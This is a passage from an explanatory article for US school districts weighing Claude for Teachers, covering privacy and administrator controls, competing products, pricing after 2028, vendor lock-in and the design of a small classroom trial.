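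At least one district has blocked the July version. In *Anthropic Launched Claude for Teachers. We Blocked It for Our District*, Phillips wrote that his district did so even though he considers Claude one of the best models available. When staff put district data into an unapproved application, his district handles it like a data breach. It has to find out who opened accounts, which students' data they uploaded, and whether the company can prove it deleted the data. He said that Google and OpenAI had asked him and other district technology leaders to look for problems in their plans before major school launches, and he doubted that Anthropic had consulted enough of them.

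He also expected a sales tactic in which a company gives teachers free accounts, then tells the district that hundreds of its staff already use the product and offers to sell it the controls. He had some grounds for this in July, because Anthropic's guide directed administrators who wanted central controls to its discounted but paid plans for nonprofits. On 28 August, Anthropic made the district version free. This resolves the complaint about price until July 2028 and gives district leaders the role Racine wanted for them, but it came six weeks after teachers could start signing up.

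### What administrators gain and what teachers give up

An administrator with authority to accept the K-12 terms for all staff applies on the district's behalf, proves that the district controls its email domain, and connects Claude to the district's login system. Staff then open Claude with the same login they use for their other school software (single sign-on).

Administrators can choose which features, AI models and connectors each role may use. A district could, for example, let all teachers use lesson planning but limit Claude Code to those who teach computing. Administrators can also write instructions that apply to everyone and see how many staff use Claude in each school.

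A district needs to check two settings before its teachers start planning lessons. According to Anthropic's set-up guide, no connectors are on by default. If that includes the Learning Commons connector, Claude can't look up the teachers' standards until the district turns it on. The organisation also starts with a limit of 500 seats, so a district that needs more has to request them before it moves staff in.

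Staff get the same usage limits as teachers with individual accounts. Billing for extra usage is off unless an administrator turns it on, so the district won't get a surprise bill, but a teacher who reaches the limit has to wait.

In return, teachers lose some privacy and control. According to Anthropic's support page, the district's "primary owner", its most senior administrator on Claude, can switch on the Compliance API, which lets the owner open or erase any staff member's conversations, uploaded files and projects. This could help a district investigate a leak or answer a parent's request for records. But the district could also read a conversation in which a teacher asks Claude how to handle a disagreement with the principal.

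Other people might also be able to read teachers' chats. Shipman & Goodwin's *Anthropic Launches Free Claude for Teachers AI Tool* advises Connecticut districts to consider how the state's freedom of information and record retention laws apply to what teachers create with such tools. Before staff join, a district should write down who may read chats and why, and how long it will keep them.

Teachers who already have an account on the district's domain get 30 days to bring over what will transfer or start afresh. If they do nothing, Anthropic closes the account and deletes its contents. Starting the 30 days in late June could delete a year of a teacher's lessons while the teacher is on holiday, so October would be safer. The move is also a good time to ask whether anyone uploaded student data before the district authorised it, so that those files don't move into the new organisation unchecked.

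### The main alternatives

The large companies' products currently differ little in price. ChatGPT for Teachers is free for verified US educators through June 2028, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teachers*. Google (2026) offers Gemini for Education free, and schools can pay for a higher tier, AI Pro, with larger allowances. Microsoft includes Copilot Chat with school subscriptions to Microsoft 365 and provides its lesson planning tool, Teach, at no extra cost. It charges $18 per user a month for the full Copilot, which can draw on a user's documents, emails and meetings.

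MagicSchool and Brisk Teaching were selling AI tools for teachers before Anthropic did. Districts should get a current quote from each, since the price may depend on the number of staff and the features. The District Filing, a site that reviews school software, reports that MagicSchool sends tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a school that chooses it over Claude for Teachers may still get some lessons that Claude wrote.

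The products differ more in other ways:

| Product | Standards and curriculum data | Privacy terms | Administrators' control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Teachers | Learning Commons' standards, components and progressions, plus Illustrative Mathematics and OpenSciEd | No training on teachers' data; K-12 data agreement | Single sign-on, roles, choice of connectors, access to chats |
| ChatGPT for Teachers | Learning Commons' standards, components and progressions | No training by default; student data agreement | Single sign-on, roles, usage figures |
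| Gemini for Education | Drafts lessons aligned with standards | Schools own their data; no advertising in core services | Access by school unit or group of users |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Adjusts materials to match standards | Business-level data protection; the teachers' union standard | Central controls on security, use and AI agents |
| MagicSchool | Ask which standards data it uses | Data agreement signed by the school | District dashboards, custom tools, moderation rules |

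Google and Microsoft both advertise alignment with standards, but a district should ask where their tools get the text of the standards. A model that relies on its training data for a standard may produce an old version or another state's.

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026) announced a standard data agreement that covers 16 states, including Texas, New York and Illinois, and a separate one for California. Districts in those states can adopt existing privacy terms instead of negotiating their own. Sparks reported that Anthropic and Microsoft have signed the AFT's privacy standard, while OpenAI was still negotiating with the union in September.

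Administrators should also find out which features a company can turn on without asking them. Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* says the feature is on by default for teachers and students of all ages, although students need access to one of Google's AI apps before they see it. This autumn Google added a Gemini tab for students in districts that had already allowed those apps. Education Week reported that schools didn't get their usual chance to vet the change. According to Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools*, several administrators learned about it only afterwards. This risk is smaller with Claude for Teachers because it has no student accounts.

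In September, New York City blocked AI for about 600,000 students up to grade 8, and Los Angeles imposed its own restrictions within hours, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Districts that restrict student use may still allow a tool for staff. But some parents want a moratorium on AI in classrooms, including Kelly Clancy, a New York mother interviewed in Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. They may see little difference between students using AI and students bringing home worksheets that AI wrote, so it would be better to tell families before a trial starts.

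### Is Claude different enough?

Benjamin Riley of Cognitive Resonance tried the ready-made lesson planning prompt and told Langreo that the product looked no different from what OpenAI and Google offered. Drew Bent of Anthropic replied that teachers had found existing AI tools useful but too far removed from what they were teaching, and poor at showing where students get stuck. He pointed to the standards, learning progressions and published curricula that Claude can look up, and to the skills that Anthropic had developed with Learning Commons and checked with teachers.

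Bent had a reasonable case in July, but part of it no longer holds. OpenAI's plugin for K-12 educators now connects to the same Knowledge Graph, and Learning Commons describes itself as shared infrastructure for both companies. Developers can also use Anthropic's lesson planning and differentiation skills with any language model.

Claude's clearest remaining advantage is its access to lessons from Illustrative Mathematics and OpenSciEd, which Learning Commons doesn't list among the data it provides to ChatGPT. This could matter a lot to a grade 4 teacher who uses Illustrative Mathematics. A grade 8 history teacher can get the wording of the state's standard from either product, and Riley's judgement seems about right for that teacher.

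Riley also complained about usage limits. He had access to Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced model, for only three days, and the one task he gave it used up his allowance in 30 minutes. That task was playing Zork, a 1970s text adventure game, so his experience is weak evidence of how many lessons a teacher could plan.

Few other teachers appear to have published an account of using the product. Dylan Kane, the Colorado maths teacher, hadn't tried it when he criticised it. In Edutopia's *Is anyone planning to use Claude for Teachers?* (2026), a former grade 4 teacher who uses Claude heavily wrote that the announcement was disappointing and showed little understanding of teachers' daily work. This was also a reaction to the launch. The favourable accounts come mainly from two teachers Anthropic chose for its launch post.

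Adoption figures aren't enough to decide on either. OpenAI reports that it works with more than 100 school organisations in 30 states, which together employ over 300,000 educators and staff. The organisations include the public schools of Baltimore, Fort Worth and Virginia Beach. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a comparable figure. The best-known district using Claude for Teachers is Detroit, where Anthropic planned to train teachers at a handful of schools for its evaluation. Bent told Chalkbeat that Detroit was already using other Claude products in a way that impressed the company, so Detroit may be a more favourable setting than most districts.

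Staff who have accounts also may not use them. OpenAI counted about 800,000 messages about lesson planning from educators between 1 January and 16 July 2026. If they all came from the nearly 150,000 staff in its first group of districts, that is about five messages each in six and a half months. OpenAI didn't say how many people the count covered, so the true average could be quite different. Still, a district should ask any supplier how many staff use the product each week and what they use it for.

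### What it could cost after July 2028

Anthropic hopes to keep Claude for Teachers free but hasn't promised to. OpenAI says it may start charging for its teacher version of ChatGPT after June 2028, but that it aims to keep it affordable and will give notice. The two free periods end within weeks of each other, so a district can't assume that ChatGPT will be a free replacement if Claude becomes expensive.

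Riley thinks the obvious motive for giving such tools away is to get users first and make money from them later. He found it odd that Anthropic would do this, since it earns its money from businesses and there is little to be made in schools. Anthropic might also want goodwill, or teachers who will recommend Claude elsewhere. Bent's statement that the education team has no revenue goals doesn't rule out any of these motives, because another team could set the price in 2028.

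Anthropic's current prices give a rough idea of what a district with 500 teachers might pay. Its Team plan costs $20 a month per standard seat with annual billing, according to Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*, but allows only 150 seats. The district would need the Enterprise plan. The software company Morph checked prices in November 2026 and listed Enterprise at $20 per user a month, with all usage billed on top:

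500 teachers × $20 × 12 months = $120,000 a year, before usage

If each teacher also used $5 of computing a month (an invented figure), the total would rise to $150,000. Microsoft's full Copilot, at $18, would cost the same district $108,000 on top of its Microsoft 365 subscription.

A nonprofit discount could halve the basic cost of Claude. Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for nonprofits* lists Enterprise at $10 per user a month, or $60,000 a year for 500 teachers. K-12 schools are eligible but government agencies aren't, and a public district could count as either. Anthropic's July guide says that districts qualify. The nonprofit page still names models from 2025, so its price may also be out of date. A district should get both its eligibility and the price in writing.

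It also doesn't need to buy a seat for every teacher. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 32% of teachers used AI every week. If the same share of the 500 teachers wanted Claude, it would need 160 seats, which would cost $38,400 at full price before usage charges.

### How to avoid depending on one supplier

Teachers can easily protect their work by saving finished plans and worksheets outside Claude, as ordinary files on the school's drive, labelled by grade, standard and unit. They then lose little when an account closes. They can also save good prompts and any instructions the district has written for all its staff, since another AI tool could use these with few changes.

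Learning Commons makes switching products easier than it would have been a year ago. Its plugins for ChatGPT and Claude get their data from the same server, so a teacher who switches can still look up the same standards and progressions. Scheduled tasks in Cowork and links to other classroom software would be harder to move, so a school should be slower to build its daily routines around them.

Schools should also keep their curriculum. A district that stops paying for a maths programme because Claude can write lessons will have neither if Claude becomes too expensive.

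The district should check that the contract gives it the right to export its data in a usable form. Microsoft's copy of the union standard gives districts this right when they switch providers, and a district could ask Anthropic to confirm the same right. If the district stops using the tool, it should promptly check that the files Anthropic returns will open, because Anthropic deletes its own copies within 30 days.

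Once a year, a few teachers could make the same ten requests in Claude and in another product the district already has. This takes an afternoon and shows how much the district would lose by dropping Claude. By January 2028, the district should also ask Anthropic for a price, while it still has time to budget for the next school year or choose another product.

### A small trial

A district can learn a fair amount from an eight-week trial with 24 teachers. The numbers below are suggestions, and a single school could run a smaller version with neighbouring schools.

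1. **Choose the teachers.** Take 12 who teach grade 4 maths, where the Knowledge Graph has the most data, and 12 who teach history, where it has little more than the standards. Include new teachers, experienced ones and some who doubt that AI will help. Train them all before the first week, and give them clear rules on student data.
2. **Choose the lessons by chance.** Each week, every teacher picks one lesson that they would have to prepare anyway. For each teacher, draw lots to decide which four weeks they use Claude and which four they prepare as usual. "As usual" should include Gemini, Copilot or anything else they already use, because the district needs to know what Claude adds to that.
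3. **Time the whole job.** Teachers start a timer when they begin and stop it when the materials are ready for class. The time must include checking and correcting. They should write it down the same day, since estimates at the end of term are likely to be too generous.
4. **Score the finished lessons.** Pick one Claude lesson and one ordinary lesson at random from each teacher, 48 in all. Put them in the same plain layout and have two colleagues score them without knowing which is which. A few criteria from the published rubrics are enough, plus two that need local knowledge: whether every answer and source is correct, and whether the lesson fits what the class did the week before.
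5. **Keep Claude's first drafts.** Comparing them with the finished lessons shows how many faults the teachers caught, and how bad the lessons would be if a tired teacher printed them unchecked.
6. **Ask the students.** After each of these lessons, students answer an exit ticket and rate on paper how interesting the lesson was, without giving their names.

The student ratings will reveal only large problems, so they would probably miss a fall in motivation as small as the one in the Turkish trial. Students' answers could also depend on what the school tells them. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, reports that students' motivation can suffer when they know their teachers used AI. If only the Claude worksheets are labeled as made with AI, the ratings will partly measure what students think of AI.

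The district should decide what would make it stop before it sees any results. Reasonable rules might be:

- Pause at once if someone enters student information that the district hasn't authorised, and find out why before continuing.
- Stop in a subject if Claude saves less than 5 minutes a lesson on average, after checking.
- Stop if three or more of the 24 scored Claude lessons reached students with a wrong answer, false fact or invented source, and the ordinary lessons had fewer.
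- Stop if the Claude lessons fail any essential criterion at least five more times than the ordinary ones.
- Don't expand if fewer than a third of the teachers are still using Claude a month after the trial, when nobody is asking them to. Use fell over time in both English trials, and early enthusiasm may not last.

Suppose the maths lessons take 38 minutes to prepare without Claude and 27 with it, an average saving of 11 minutes. With only 12 teachers, that average is uncertain. If the teachers' individual savings have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the standard error is 15 ÷ √12, or about 4.3 minutes, and the true average saving could plausibly be from about 2 to 20 minutes. The result satisfies the rule, but it would be sensible to repeat the trial with more maths teachers before relying on the figure.

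A school can use the same result to judge the price. Saving 11 minutes on one such lesson a week adds up to 6.6 hours over a 36-week school year. A seat at $240 a year would then cost about $36 for each hour saved, before usage charges. If the true saving is only 2 minutes a lesson, the seat would cost $200 for each hour saved.

Suppose history preparation usually takes 42 minutes but takes 44 with Claude, because teachers have to look up every source and quotation. The district would stop using Claude to plan history lessons, even if the teachers enjoyed it, but could keep using it for maths.
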